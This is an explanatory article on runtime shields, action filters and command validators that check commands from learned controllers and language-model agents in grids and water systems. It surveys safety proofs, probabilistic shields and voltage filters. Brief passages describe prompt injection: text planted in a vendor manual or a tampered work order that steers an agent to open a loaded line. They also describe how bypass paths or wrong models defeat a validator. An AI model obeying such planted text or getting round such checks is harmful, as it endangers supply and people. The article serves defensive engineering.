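# Command validation for AI-controlled critical infrastructure: shields, action filters and conflict detection

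## What a command validator does and what its guarantee depends on

A command validator intercepts each command a controller sends to equipment and either passes it on, changes it or blocks it. Researchers and engineers design validators for power grids, water systems, chemical plants, cooling plants and communication networks, where a wrong command can cut off supply, damage equipment or injure people. Interest in validators has grown as machine-learned controllers, and more recently agents built on large language models, have begun to issue commands that used to come from human operators or conventional control software.

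A command validator goes by several names. A *shield*, in the strict sense, is a validator computed from a formal safety rule and a model of the system, though some authors use the word for any runtime check. An *action filter* replaces an unsafe command with the nearest permitted one. Computer scientists who study the general theory use the terms *runtime enforcement* or *execution monitoring*.

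### The control loop

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the basic control loop. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares it with a target, the *set point*, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries out the command, the process responds, and the sensor measures again.

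In a large power grid or pipe network, sensors cover only part of the system and their readings contain errors. Software therefore combines the readings into an estimate of the whole state, including flows, pressures, voltages and which switches are open. The controller and any validator both rely on that estimate.

Control loops are also nested. A supervisory controller chooses set points, and regulatory controllers below it hold each local quantity at its set point, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. At a still lower level, protective relays disconnect a line or machine when a reading crosses a threshold, following their own local program without waiting for the control centre. Some hazardous plants add a separate safety instrumented system with its own sensors and actuators. A command validator supplements these layers rather than replacing them. It checks a command before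 the equipment carries it out, whereas a protective trip happens after the system has crossed a limit, and the trip itself can cause harm.

An engineer who writes a conventional controller can usually state its rule and analyse it before the plant starts. A learned policy is a function, usually a neural network, that takes the estimated state and returns a command. Its parameters come from training that rewards good results, so the engineer has no such rule to analyse. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, point out that nobody knows a learning system's behaviour in advance, so nobody can verify beforehand that it is safe, even if it is. Training adds to the problem because the learner tries random actions to find out what they do. Better training data, detectors for unfamiliar inputs and more robust networks all help, but in their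 view none gives a strict or even a probabilistic guarantee.

A language-model agent turns a request in ordinary language, together with documents, alarms and work orders, into a structured command for other software to execute. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026), which describes a prototype validator for such agents in power grids, identifies two weaknesses in them. The agent predicts text rather than solving the equations of a power network, so it can produce a correctly formatted command without accounting for its physical effect. The text it reads also mixes trusted instructions with material that an outsider may have written, so a sentence planted in a vendor's manual can steer the command. Of the five earlier language-model systems for grids that the paper lists, four execute actions. Three of those report no deterministic check of what an action will do to the grid, and the fourth relies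 on a language-model sandbox.

A validator takes only the proposed command and the state of the system as inputs, not the controller's reasons for the command. The same validator can therefore check commands from a neural network, a language model or a human.

### Well formed, authorised, physically safe

A command should be well formed, authorised and physically safe in the present state of the system. It is well formed if it names a real breaker and its number falls within the allowed range, and authorised if the controller or person giving it is allowed to do so. Ordinary software checks the form with a schema and the authorisation with access rights, but neither check shows whether the command is physically safe.

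Opening a power line in Germany illustrates the gap. *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, by UCTE, then the association of continental Europe's grid operators, describes how the German grid operator E.ON Netz disconnected a 380-kilovolt double line that evening so that a shipyard could move a new ship down the river Ems. The command was routine, since such disconnections had happened several times in previous years. It was also authorised, because the two neighbouring operators, TenneT and RWE TSO, had agreed to it minutes before, each satisfied that its own grid would stay secure.

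Nobody had computed whether E.ON Netz's grid, as it stood that night, would still meet the *N-1 criterion* after the switching. The criterion requires that the loss of any single line or generator not set off a cascade. Earlier studies on planning data had found no violation, but the shipyard had since asked for the switching to happen three hours sooner, and the operators could not make their planned cut in cross-border trade in time. In its interim report later that month, UCTE (2006) found that E.ON Netz had relied on empirical judgement without a numerical simulation, and that the grid did not meet the criterion. Half an hour after the switching, another line tripped. More followed within moments, the European grid split into three parts, and over 15 million households lost power.

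Rafy gives a similar example for a language-model agent. The agent receives a tampered work order that calls for opening a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code. The command fits the schema, but carrying it out overloads another line or cuts off part of the network.

### Limits, safe states and recoverable states

To check whether a command is physically safe, a validator needs defined limits. An *action constraint* limits the command itself, for instance "this valve may open by at most 10% at a time", and a validator can test it without predicting anything. A *state constraint* limits what the system does afterwards, for instance "the current in this line stays below 2,000 amperes". To test a state constraint in advance, the validator has to predict the command's effect, which requires a model of the system.

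The *safe set*, S, contains every state that satisfies all the stated limits. In Rafy's prototype, these are the states in which the network stays connected and every line flow, every generator's output and the amount of disconnected load are within bounds. The validator releases a command a in the present state x if the command is well formed and the next state predicted by the model, f(x, a), lies in S.

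That rule checks one step ahead, which may not be far enough. For example, a boiler's pressure may be just under its limit while the heat already in it will push the pressure over, whatever anyone does with the valves. The boiler is still in the safe set S, but no command can keep it there. The *recoverable set*, R, excludes such states. It is the largest subset of S such that, for every state x in R, at least one command a keeps f(x, a, w) in R for every disturbance w that the model allows. Commands can be chosen to guarantee that the system stays safe indefinitely if it starts in R, but not if it starts outside. R is also called the winning region or the control-invariant set. For systems with continuous quantities, no algorithm can compute R in general.

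Much of the older work on run-time checking ignores this difference, because its monitors intervene only when a violation is imminent. Könighofer and colleagues warn that this may be too late for a learned controller in a physical system. The check has to account for future steps, and the designer may not know how many steps are enough.

The *fallback* is what happens after the validator refuses a command. The equipment may stay as it is, a backup controller may take over, or a human operator may decide. Rafy's prototype leaves the grid unchanged, lists the limits the command would have broken, and passes the case to an operator or a separately certified controller.

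### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the basic result in computer security on what such a component can achieve in principle. It studies monitors that watch a program step by step and can intervene only by stopping it when the next step would break a rule. Any rule such a monitor enforces must meet three conditions: each run of the program can be judged by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs; no later step can repair a run that has broken the rule; and every violation shows up after a finite number of steps. Rules of this kind are called *safety properties*, and they state that some bad thing never happens.

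A monitor cannot enforce a *liveness property*, a promise that something good will eventually happen. In one of Schneider's examples, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken payment from doing anything other than deliver, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller may do nothing. For a waterworks, "the pressure in this main never exceeds 8 bar" is a safety property, and "every district eventually gets water" is a liveness property.

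The result holds in one direction only, because monitors cannot enforce some safety properties either. Schneider's example is the rule that nobody waits for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. A monitor cannot enforce this by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) turned this point into a general condition for enforceability by separating the events that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure", because it can block logins during that time. It cannot enforce "a delivery follows every request within three time units", because the passage of time, which it can only observe, breaks the rule. Infrastructure has many events that a validator can only observe, such as a rise in demand or a pump failure, because they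 do not pass through it for approval.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that a monitor able to suppress a program's steps and insert its own can enforce essentially every computable safety property and some rules that are not safety properties. This contradicts Schneider's view that replacing an unacceptable step with an acceptable one makes no material difference to what a monitor can enforce. Their monitor holds back the program's steps while letting the program run on as if they had taken effect, and carries them out only once the whole sequence turns out to be legal, much as a database handles a transaction.

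That trick mostly fails on physical equipment because, as Ligatti and colleagues note, a monitor cannot pretend to have carried out a step that needs a response from the outside world, or one whose effect depends on when it happens. Their example is sending an email. Opening a breaker looks like another, since the controller's next command depends on the currents that actually flow.

Insertion remains useful. To enforce "the relief valve opens within three seconds of a high-pressure reading", a validator must be able to open the valve itself, not only refuse commands, and the valve must work. Replacement addresses the more common problem that the process keeps running while the validator checks a command. According to Könighofer and colleagues, an enforcer cannot halt the environment, so it must immediately choose whether to execute the command or a safe substitute. Some shields replace an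 unsafe command after the controller has chosen it, and others remove the unsafe options before the controller chooses.

### Four questions to ask of any guarantee

Claims that a validator "guarantees safety" vary widely in what they cover. Rafy states his guarantee as a proposition with explicit assumptions, so it is a good example of what such a guarantee depends on.

1. **Which property does the validator enforce?** A guarantee covers the limits that someone wrote down. Rafy's limits concern connectivity, power flows, generation and disconnected load. They leave out voltage, so a released command may still cause a voltage problem.

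2. **On which model and measurements does it rest?** Rafy's proof assumes that the model predicts exactly every quantity that the limits mention. A stale record of which lines are open, or a wrong equipment rating, voids it. In 2006 the relays at the two ends of the line that tripped first had different settings, 3,000 amperes at E.ON Netz's end and 2,100 at RWE TSO's, and according to E.ON Netz its dispatchers did not know the lower figure. A simulation that used 3,000 amperes for both ends would have misplaced the limit by almost half.

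3. **Is there complete mediation?** This means that every command reaches the equipment through the validator and by no other path. Rafy assumes both that every request goes through the check and that the actuator executes nothing else. Schneider adds that the monitored program must have no means of altering the monitor. A maintenance login that reaches the same breaker directly defeats the guarantee, however good the check.

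4. **Does a safe command always remain available?** If the validator keeps the system inside R, the answer is yes by definition, within the model. If it only checks that the next state lies in S, the system can arrive at a state from which every command is unsafe, including no command at all. The validator then has nothing safe to release.

### False acceptance, false block and the cost of refusing

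A validator can release an unsafe command, which is a *false acceptance*, or refuse a safe one, which is a *false block*. Ligatti and colleagues define the corresponding ideals. A monitor is sound if everything it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of runs that already obey the rule. The false acceptance rate is measured as a share of unsafe commands and the false block rate as a share of safe ones. Either rate means little without the other, because a validator can avoid all false acceptances by refusing every command, or all false blocks by releasing every command.

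False acceptance depends heavily on *model mismatch*, the difference between the real system and the model or measurements that the validator uses. In Rafy's simulations, the validator accepted no unsafe commands when it used the same model as the test that scored it. It accepted 30% of unsafe commands when the true line ratings were 20% below the modelled ones. Wider safety margins would lower that figure but block more safe commands, and Rafy leaves that balance to the operator.

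In the programs Schneider considers, a monitor that forbids every step is useless but breaks no safety rule. A physical system can become unsafe even if every command is refused, because the equipment stays at its last setting while conditions around it keep changing.

The events of 4 November 2006 also show this. Between 22:05 and 22:07, the load on the critical line from Landesbergen to Wehrendorf rose by 100 megawatts and passed RWE TSO's warning value. RWE TSO asked for urgent action, and E.ON Netz's dispatchers joined two busbars, the conductors that connect lines inside a substation. They expected this to lower the current by about 80 amperes. It instead raised the current by 67 amperes, according to later simulations, and the line tripped. A validator with an accurate model should have refused that command, but refusal alone would have left the line above its warning value. The dispatchers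 knew of another remedy, changing the output of nearby power stations, which E.ON Netz had used several times in similar situations. A validator that refused every command would have blocked that remedy too.

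## A shield for a water tank: computing which commands are safe

For a system with finitely many states, an algorithm can compute the recoverable set in advance and tabulate the commands that keep the system inside it. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues did this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. The shield protects the system during and after training.

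### The tank and its rule

The paper's running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way not known beforehand. The agent controls the inflow valve and should learn to keep energy use low. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open and none if it is closed, while 0 to 1 litre flows out in either case. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

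The designer writes the safety rule in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step", where a step is one second. The rule for the tank has four parts, and all of them must hold:

```
G(level > 0)
G(level < 100)
G((open and X close) → (XX close and XXX close))
G((close and X open) → (XX open and XXX open))
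```

If the valve is open now and closed a second later, the third line requires it to stay closed for two more seconds. The fourth line likewise requires a valve that has just opened to stay open for two more seconds. Energy does not appear in the rule, because the designer specifies only what must never happen and leaves the rest to the agent.

### From the rule to a game

Software translates the formula into an automaton, a finite set of states with transitions between them. The automaton reads the observations and commands one by one and moves to an error state as soon as they break the rule. To check the formula's last two lines, it must track how recently the valve switched.

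A second automaton describes the tank. Alshiekh and colleagues call it an *abstraction* because it leaves out everything that does not matter for safety, such as the heater. It includes only how the level can change. Each second, the level can rise by 0 to 2 litres with the valve open or fall by 0 to 1 litre with the valve closed. The abstraction must be conservative, meaning that it allows every sequence of levels and commands that the real tank can produce, but it may also allow sequences that never occur. The designer therefore needs reliable bounds on the flows but not their exact values.

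The algorithm combines the two automata into a game between the environment, which picks the next observation, and the controller, which picks the next command. The controller wins if play never reaches the error state. For the tank, the game has 602 states. The algorithm treats the environment as an opponent, so a command counts as safe only if it is safe for every movement of the water level that the abstraction allows.

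The recoverable set R consists of the states from which the controller can guarantee that the rule is never broken. To find it, the algorithm starts with all states that satisfy the rule and removes each one in which no command is certain to lead to a remaining state. Each removal can leave other states without a safe command, so the algorithm repeats the pass until it removes nothing. The process ends because the number of states is finite. For each state in R, the algorithm then records in a table the commands that are certain to lead to another state in R. At run time, the shield only looks up the current state in this table.

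### Five levels by hand

A tank with five safe levels, 1 to 5, is small enough to work through on paper. In each step, an open valve raises the level by 0 to 2, and a closed valve lowers it by 0 to 1. After the valve switches, it must hold its new position for two steps, including the step that begins with the switch.

Suppose the level is 3, the valve is closed, and the controller sends a command to open it. After one step the level is at most 5, which is safe. But the valve has to stay open for a second step, after which the level can reach 7, which is unsafe. A one-step check would permit the command, but the shield blocks it because it also accounts for the second step.

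Each state consists of the water level, the valve's position, and whether the valve is free to switch or locked for one more step. There are 20 states with a safe level. The algorithm's first pass removes three of them, because the controller cannot switch a locked valve to prevent an unsafe level. If the valve is locked open at level 4 or 5, the next step can take the level to 6 or 7. If it is locked closed at level 1, the level can fall to 0. The second pass removes nothing, so the remaining 17 states form R. The table omits the command to open the valve at level 3 because it can lead to level 5 with the valve locked open, which is outside R.

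The permitted commands when the valve is free to switch are as follows.

| Level | Valve open: one-step check | Valve open: shield | Valve closed: one-step check | Valve closed: shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay open | stay open | open | open |
| 2 | stay open or close | stay open | stay closed or open | stay closed |
| 3 | stay open or close | stay open or close | stay closed or open | stay closed |
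| 4 | close | close | stay closed | stay closed |
| 5 | close | close | stay closed | stay closed |

The shield leaves the controller almost no freedom in so small a tank, but far more in the 100-litre tank. There it forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second with no outflow add 6 litres. When the level gets too low, it forces the valve open until the level is back at 4 litres. Between those levels, the controller can open or close the valve freely, subject to the three-second rule.

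The table is reliable only if the flow bounds used to compute it are accurate. If a partly blocked pipe in the five-level tank limited the rise to 1 per step, opening at level 3 would be safe, but the shield would refuse it, a false block. If a stronger pump could raise the level by 3 per step, opening at level 1 could take it to 7, and the shield would still permit it.

### A list of safe commands or a corrected command

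A shield can act before or after the agent chooses. A *pre-shield* sends the agent the list of permitted commands, and the agent picks one from the list. Machine-learning engineers call this action masking. A *post-shield* receives the command that the agent has already chosen, forwards it if the table permits it, and otherwise sends a permitted command in its place. (Alshiekh and colleagues use the terms "preemptive" and "post-posed".)

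A post-shield is easier to add to an existing plant than a pre-shield, which needs an agent that can choose from a list. A post-shield works with any controller, including one that has finished training and was never meant to have a shield. In the basic construction, however, it replaces an unsafe command with an arbitrary permitted one, which may be poor for the task. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the agent submit a ranked list of commands, and the shield takes the first safe one.

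When the post-shield replaces a command during training, the agent can either record a penalty for the unsafe command or credit it with the reward that the substitute earned. If the agent credits the unsafe command, it never learns to avoid such commands, because the shield always corrects them. Even with penalties, the final policy may still issue unsafe commands. Either way, the post-shield has to stay in place after training to preserve the safety guarantee, even if the agent seems to have learned to be safe.

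### What the proof covers

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties. The first, *correctness*, means that every run of the shielded system obeys the rule and that the shield always has at least one command to permit. This holds because, by construction, every permitted command leads to a state in R, whichever of the outcomes allowed by the abstraction occurs, and every state in R has a permitted command. The proof assumes that the abstraction is conservative and that the environment behaves like a *Markov decision process*, a model in which each command leads to possible next states with fixed probabilities. It also assumes that the observations are correct, so it no longer applies if a level sensor reads 5 litres too low.

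A shield satisfies *minimal interference* if it refuses a command only when, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, the command would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove. That environment need not be the real one, so the shield can still block many commands that would have been harmless in the actual tank. The coarser the abstraction, the more of them it will block.

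A shield built exactly to this recipe stops protecting the tank once the tank behaves in a way the abstraction rules out. Suppose a leak drains the tank faster than the abstraction allows. The controller only has to work in environments that match the abstraction, so the game counts this as a win for the controller. Play moves to what the paper calls a "paradise state", from which the controller cannot lose, and the table permits every command from then on. Reaching this state proves that the abstraction is wrong, so an engineer can use it to trigger an alarm and a fallback.

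### The experiments

The experiments covered grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game *Seaquest* and the water tank. All the times the paper reports for computing a shield are two seconds or less.

In the grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall. One grid also had bombs, on which the robot could stay for at most two consecutive steps, and the other had a moving opponent to avoid. Only the unshielded robots collected penalties for unsafe moves. In the grid with the opponent, only one robot found the best route. It had a shield, ranked three actions at a time and received no penalty for corrected actions. The car, which learned to drive around a block, never crashed with a shield but was still crashing at the end of training without one. In *Seaquest*, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing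 too early without rescued divers, and the scores stayed about the same. In the water tank, all the agents reached an optimal policy, but the shielded ones reached it much sooner.

The absence of violations is not very informative, because it follows from the proof whenever the abstraction fits the simulator. The more useful finding is that shielding did not reduce performance in any of the four settings and sped up learning in most of them. Later work on car platoons, described below, found otherwise.

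### When no command is certainly safe

The flows in the tank have hard limits, but many hazards do not. A pump may fail at any moment with a small probability, and a worst-case game assumes it can fail at every step. The shield may then refuse nearly every command, or R may be empty.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, replaced the worst case with probabilities. For each command a, their method computes val(a), the smallest achievable probability of a violation if the agent issues a now and chooses as safely as possible afterwards. The shield permits a if

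δ · val(a) ≤ the lowest val among the available commands,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the operator sets. With δ = 1 only the safest commands remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. With δ = 0.5 a command may carry up to twice the risk of the safest one. The safest command always passes, so the shield never runs out of options. On the other hand, the standard is relative: if the safest command carries a 20% risk, δ = 0.5 also lets through a command with a 40% risk.

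Jansen and colleagues tried this on the arcade game *Pac-Man*, with a shield that looked ten steps ahead and used a model of the ghosts' behavior, learned by watching them in small mazes. In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the agent won 4% of its training games without the shield and 84% with it. The shield raised the share from 4% to 40% with two ghosts, and from 1% to 7% with three. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, neither agent won a game, although the shielded one scored higher. Looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the player from being encircled, which is the same problem that looking one step ahead has, but at a longer range. In a simulated warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised a forklift's success rate from 16% to 71%.

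The number val(a) is calculated on the assumption that later choices will be safe, but the shield does not enforce this. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices may therefore lead to a violation with high probability. They considered assuming the worst about later choices and setting a fixed limit on risk, but such a shield can leave the agent with no permitted command and may restrict it too much.

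Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that a probabilistic shield cannot both guarantee a limit on the risk of disaster and leave alone every controller that respects the limit. In their example, chance takes the system to one of two states with equal probability, and each state offers one safe command and one that leads to disaster. The operator accepts at most a 50% chance of disaster. A controller that picks the disastrous command in only one of the states respects this limit, but one that picks it in both is certain to cause disaster. The shield's decision can depend only on the state reached, not on what the controller would have done in the other. Permitting the disastrous command in both states therefore lets the unsafe controller through, while blocking it in either state interferes with a controller that was within the limit.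 Similar examples exist for every limit strictly between 0 and 1.

Heck and colleagues offer several weaker shields instead. Their pessimistic shield guarantees that the controller stays within the limit by assuming the most dangerous behaviour in every branch that did not occur. In their experiments, it permitted no more than a classical shield. Their optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour in those branches. It never interferes with an acceptable controller and blocks only a few clearly dangerous commands, but it does not guarantee that the controller stays within the limit.

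A third construction builds the shield from operating logs. It starts by permitting only the safest commands, then considers the logged situations and choices one at a time. For each, it computes the probability of disaster under the most dangerous controller the shield would allow if it also permitted that choice, and adds the permission only if that probability stays within the limit. The resulting shield is guaranteed safe within the model and is considerably more permissive than the pessimistic shield. The method can require very large logs, and the order of the entries matters because one permission may use up allowed risk that a more useful one needed. The shield can also grow during operation, but only between episodes, because updating it during an episode breaks the guarantee.

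It is not obvious how to apply such a limit to infrastructure. A waterworks does not run in episodes, and Jansen and colleagues point out that the probability of a violation over unlimited time is often 1. An operator who wants to keep the risk below 1% has to specify the period this covers and decide what happens to any unused allowance when the next period starts.

Uncertainty can also come from the sensors. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) describes shields that take noisy sensor readings and adjust the agent's policy towards safer actions, rather than sorting actions into safe and unsafe. This helps the agent learn, but an unsafe action can still reach the equipment because the shield only makes it less likely.

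### Large systems and online shielding

A precomputed table needs an entry for every state, and the number of states multiplies as systems grow. Two tanks of the size used in the paper that feed each other would need about 360,000 states, and three would need more than 200 million. Leaving out details that don't affect safety can greatly reduce the number of states. Jansen and colleagues reduced one *Pac-Man* maze from about 10^50 states to 10^12 by ignoring which dots had been eaten. Even so, the shield for their largest maze took about six hours to compute on a single processor core.

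*Online shielding* analyses only the situations that the system is about to enter, instead of building the table. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues observed in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) that many agents do not decide at every step. A robot that has entered a corridor, for example, has nothing to decide until it reaches the other end. The shield meanwhile works out every situation the robot might face on arrival and the risk of each option there.

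The test used a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*. Computation time grows exponentially with the number of steps the shield looks ahead. Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second in the slowest of 200 computations. Looking 20 steps ahead took less than a second on average and about three seconds at most, and close to 30 steps the average exceeded ten seconds. With a shield that looked 15 steps ahead, the trained agent won about 96% of its games, compared with 54% without a shield. It lost no games through a collision when shielded.

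Online shielding gains speed but loses two guarantees that the water-tank shield provides. First, it ensures safety only for the steps it has examined, and a state that is safe for 15 steps may still make a later failure unavoidable. Looking two steps ahead is enough in the five-level tank because the valve is never locked for longer, but few real systems have such a convenient limit. Second, its computation time has no upper bound. Könighofer and colleagues note in their 2022 survey that it therefore suits settings in which the agent can safely wait for an answer. A cooling plant that receives new set points every few minutes may be one such setting. A process that keeps changing while the shield computes needs a fallback in case the answer comes late.

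According to the survey, shields are also harder to scale when several agents share a system, because the shield has the added task of determining whose command to change. Continuous quantities are another difficulty it mentions, because no algorithm can find R for them in general. Designers therefore either restrict themselves to simple dynamics or accept a shield that blocks some safe commands.

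### Real time and timed shields

The tank's rule counts time in whole seconds, which works for a slow valve but not for equipment where a command may come at any instant and a late command is as bad as a wrong one. *It's Time to Play Safe* (Bloem, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) computes shields from *timed automata*, whose transitions can test and reset continuously running clocks. In one example, a light must stay on for between 1 and 5 time units once it is on.

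A timed shield treats waiting as one of the available actions. A timed pre-shield keeps "wait" on its list of allowed actions for as long as waiting is safe. Once "wait" is removed, the controller has to act immediately. A timed post-shield passes on the controller's outputs unchanged until one of them is wrong, or until any further delay would take the system out of the recoverable set. It then issues its own command, so it can meet a deadline that the controller is about to miss.

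After such an intervention, the shield should hand control back. This is hard because the shield cannot observe the controller's internal state and must infer from its outputs whether the two agree again. Bloem and colleagues can guarantee recovery, even within a fixed time, but only if the controller makes a single temporary error of a kind the designer listed beforehand. Covering every possible error of a given kind can require exponentially many descriptions. For some systems, no shield can guarantee recovery.

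They tested timed post-shields on a simulated platoon of cars in which a learned controller had to keep the following cars close together but more than 5 metres apart. In 1,000 runs without a shield, the ten-car platoon crashed 983 times and the two-car platoon 703 times, while the six-car platoon never crashed. (The caption of the results table gives 10,000 runs, but the average running times are only possible with 1,000.) With a shield, no platoon crashed. For every platoon size, a controller trained with the shield earned less reward than one given the shield only after training. With four cars, the average reward was 393 for the controller trained with the shield, 685 for the one given it after training, and 1,070 for the one that never had it.

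This differs from the results of Alshiekh and colleagues, who found that shielding during training did not reduce performance and could even improve it. One likely reason is that the leading car in the simulation changed its acceleration at random, so it rarely went straight from full speed to a full stop. The unshielded agent did better by following closely and taking the small risk, while the shield kept enough distance for the worst case. Bloem and colleagues call for more experiments. How much a shield reduces performance probably depends on how often the worst case occurs, which in a well-run plant may be almost never.

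### Rules that require progress, and rules that change

The water-tank shield enforces a safety property, so it can prevent an overflow but cannot guarantee that anyone gets hot water. Guaranteeing hot water is a liveness property, which a monitor that can only stop a program cannot enforce. A shield can do more if it can replace commands and has a model of which transitions are possible. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents shields that enforce progress as well as safety. They rely on *strategy templates*, which are compact descriptions of a family of winning strategies. A template turns a distant goal into local requirements, for instance that a robot which keeps returning to a certain junction must sometimes take the exit towards the charging station. The shield combines these requirements with the agent's own preferences by raising the probability of moves that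 lead to progress. An operator can adjust the size of this increase while the system is running, so that a robot with a full battery mostly follows its own policy and one with a low battery heads for the charger.

Templates are also easy to combine and can still work after some actions are lost, so the shield can adapt during operation when an operator adds a rule or an actuator fails. In the five-level tank, by contrast, a valve that sticks open invalidates the table, and someone has to compute a new one.

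These shields guarantee eventual progress but set no deadline, so a district may wait a long time for water. The demonstration also used a robot on a simulated factory floor, for which the complete graph of possible moves was available. If engineers have only an abstraction of their system, guaranteeing safety requires it to include everything that might happen, while guaranteeing progress requires it to leave out anything that might fail to happen. Anand and colleagues leave the problem of guaranteeing both from an abstraction to future work.

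### Learned and incorrect models

All these shields depend on a model that someone has to build, and Alshiekh and colleagues regard this as unavoidable. Later papers differ in how detailed that model must be. The water-tank shield needs bounds on how the system can change, and the shield of Anand and colleagues needs the graph of possible transitions but no probabilities. The shields of Jansen and of Heck and colleagues also need the probabilities, which are harder to obtain for rare failures than for the movements of a ghost in a computer game.

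Probabilities can come from data, as they did for the ghosts, but the resulting model contains errors that add up the further ahead the shield predicts. Jansen and colleagues stopped at ten steps partly for this reason. A shorter horizon avoids the least reliable predictions but misses dangers that develop slowly.

Another response is to correct the model during operation. Könighofer and colleagues describe earlier work on *adaptive shields*, which re-estimate the model's probabilities from new observations and periodically compute a new shield. This suits gradual changes such as wear in a pump. After a sudden change, the old shield stays in use until there are enough new observations, and some of those may be violations it was meant to prevent.

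Fulton and Platzer, whose work the 2022 survey also covers, use a monitor that restricts the agent to actions proven safe while the environment behaves as the proof assumes. Once observations contradict those assumptions, the proof no longer applies and the agent may choose other actions, but its training steers it back towards states that the proof's model describes. This makes unsafe behaviour less likely but doesn't rule it out. It also gives the controller a sensible course of action in a situation where the water-tank shield would permit everything.

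## Voltage control on a distribution feeder: correcting commands instead of blocking them

A distribution feeder is the local network that carries electricity from a substation to customers. Its operator has to keep the voltage everywhere within about 5% of the nominal value, or 0.95 to 1.05 *per unit*. Rooftop solar panels make this harder because they raise the voltage in full sun, and it drops when a cloud passes. The inverters that connect the panels to the feeder can counteract these swings by supplying *reactive power*, which raises the voltage, or absorbing it, which lowers the voltage. Reactive power is the part of the power in an alternating current that flows back and forth without doing any net work.

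Voltages and reactive power are continuous quantities, so a shield like the one for the water tank would need a table with infinitely many entries. But continuity also allows an action filter to correct a command instead of refusing it. If 1 unit of reactive power is too much, half a unit may be acceptable, and the filter can calculate the nearest permitted command.

### A learned controller with and without a filter

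Nguyen and Choi (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Filter for Learning-Based Control in Active Distribution Systems*, built such a filter for a controller trained by reinforcement learning. They tested it on two standard simulated feeders with 33 and 123 buses, the points where lines, customers and generators connect. At each control interval, the learned controller proposes Q_learn, a list with one reactive-power value per solar installation. The filter then solves a small optimisation problem:

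```
minimise    ‖Q − Q_learn‖
subject to  the power-flow equations
            the capacity of each inverter
            P(all voltages between 0.95 and 1.05) ≥ 0.9
            similar limits on line currents and substation power
```

The requirement is probabilistic because operators rarely know the exact resistance and reactance of their lines. Nguyen and Choi collected 50 samples of the resulting error in the model's predictions. They require the 90% probability to hold for every probability distribution close to those samples, not only for the samples themselves. The filter converts the samples into fixed error bounds and tightens the voltage limits accordingly. For instance, if the true voltage may exceed the prediction by 0.01, the filter keeps the predicted voltage below 1.04.

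The comparison included an unfiltered version of the same learning algorithm and a constrained version that measures violations separately and is designed to keep them low. The results for the 33-bus feeder were as follows.

| Controller | Violations during training (mean) | Violations in ten test days | Average power loss in test (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, with filter | 5.3 | 0 | 26.150 |
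| Learned, no filter | 1,086.3 | 0 | 25.974 |
| Constrained learning, no filter | 1,029 | 0 | 26.192 |
| No voltage control | – | 6,886 | 43.656 |

The filter removed more than 99% of the violations during training and raised power losses by 0.7% compared with the unfiltered controller, and by 3.6% on the 123-bus feeder. Solving the problem took 15 milliseconds on average on the smaller feeder and 46 on the larger one, which is negligible when the controller issues new commands every few minutes.

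The filter's benefit appeared only in training. Once trained, the controllers without a filter also kept every limit on the test days, so the experiment does not show how much the filter would help after training. It would presumably matter most on days unlike those in the training data. Nguyen and Choi also assume that the feeder's layout is known and fixed, so a switching operation missing from the model would invalidate the error bounds. They obtained the error samples by comparing the inaccurate model with an accurate one, but a real operator has no accurate model and would have to use measurements.

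*Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (2025) also found no voltage violations at any stage of training when several controllers were trained together with a correcting layer. Two methods that only penalised violations caused many at first and fewer after about 500 training episodes, but one never quite eliminated them.

Hou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DistFlow Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Voltage Magnitude Regulation in Distribution Networks*, correct commands using linear approximations of the power-flow equations instead of a full model. This turns the search for the nearest command into a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. Their controller adjusts active power from batteries and flexible loads, and a parameter adjusts the voltage limits to compensate for small errors in the linear equations. They report that the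 method kept voltages within limits in simulation, both during and after training. They prefer equations from physics to a correcting layer learned from data, because the safety of a learned layer depends on how well it was trained.

### Control barrier functions

Nguyen and Choi's filter checks only one step ahead. That is enough in their model, where voltages depend only on the power flowing at that moment, but not for equipment that takes seconds to respond, such as generators.

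A *control barrier function* h assigns each state x a number, the margin, which is zero or positive if the state is safe and negative if it is not. For an upper voltage limit of 1.05, the simplest choice is h = 1.05 − V, where V is the voltage. The filter permits a command only if the margin does not shrink too quickly:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(present state)

The designer chooses γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, the rule only requires the next state to be safe. With γ = 0.5, the margin can shrink by at most half in each step, so the system has to slow down as it approaches the limit.

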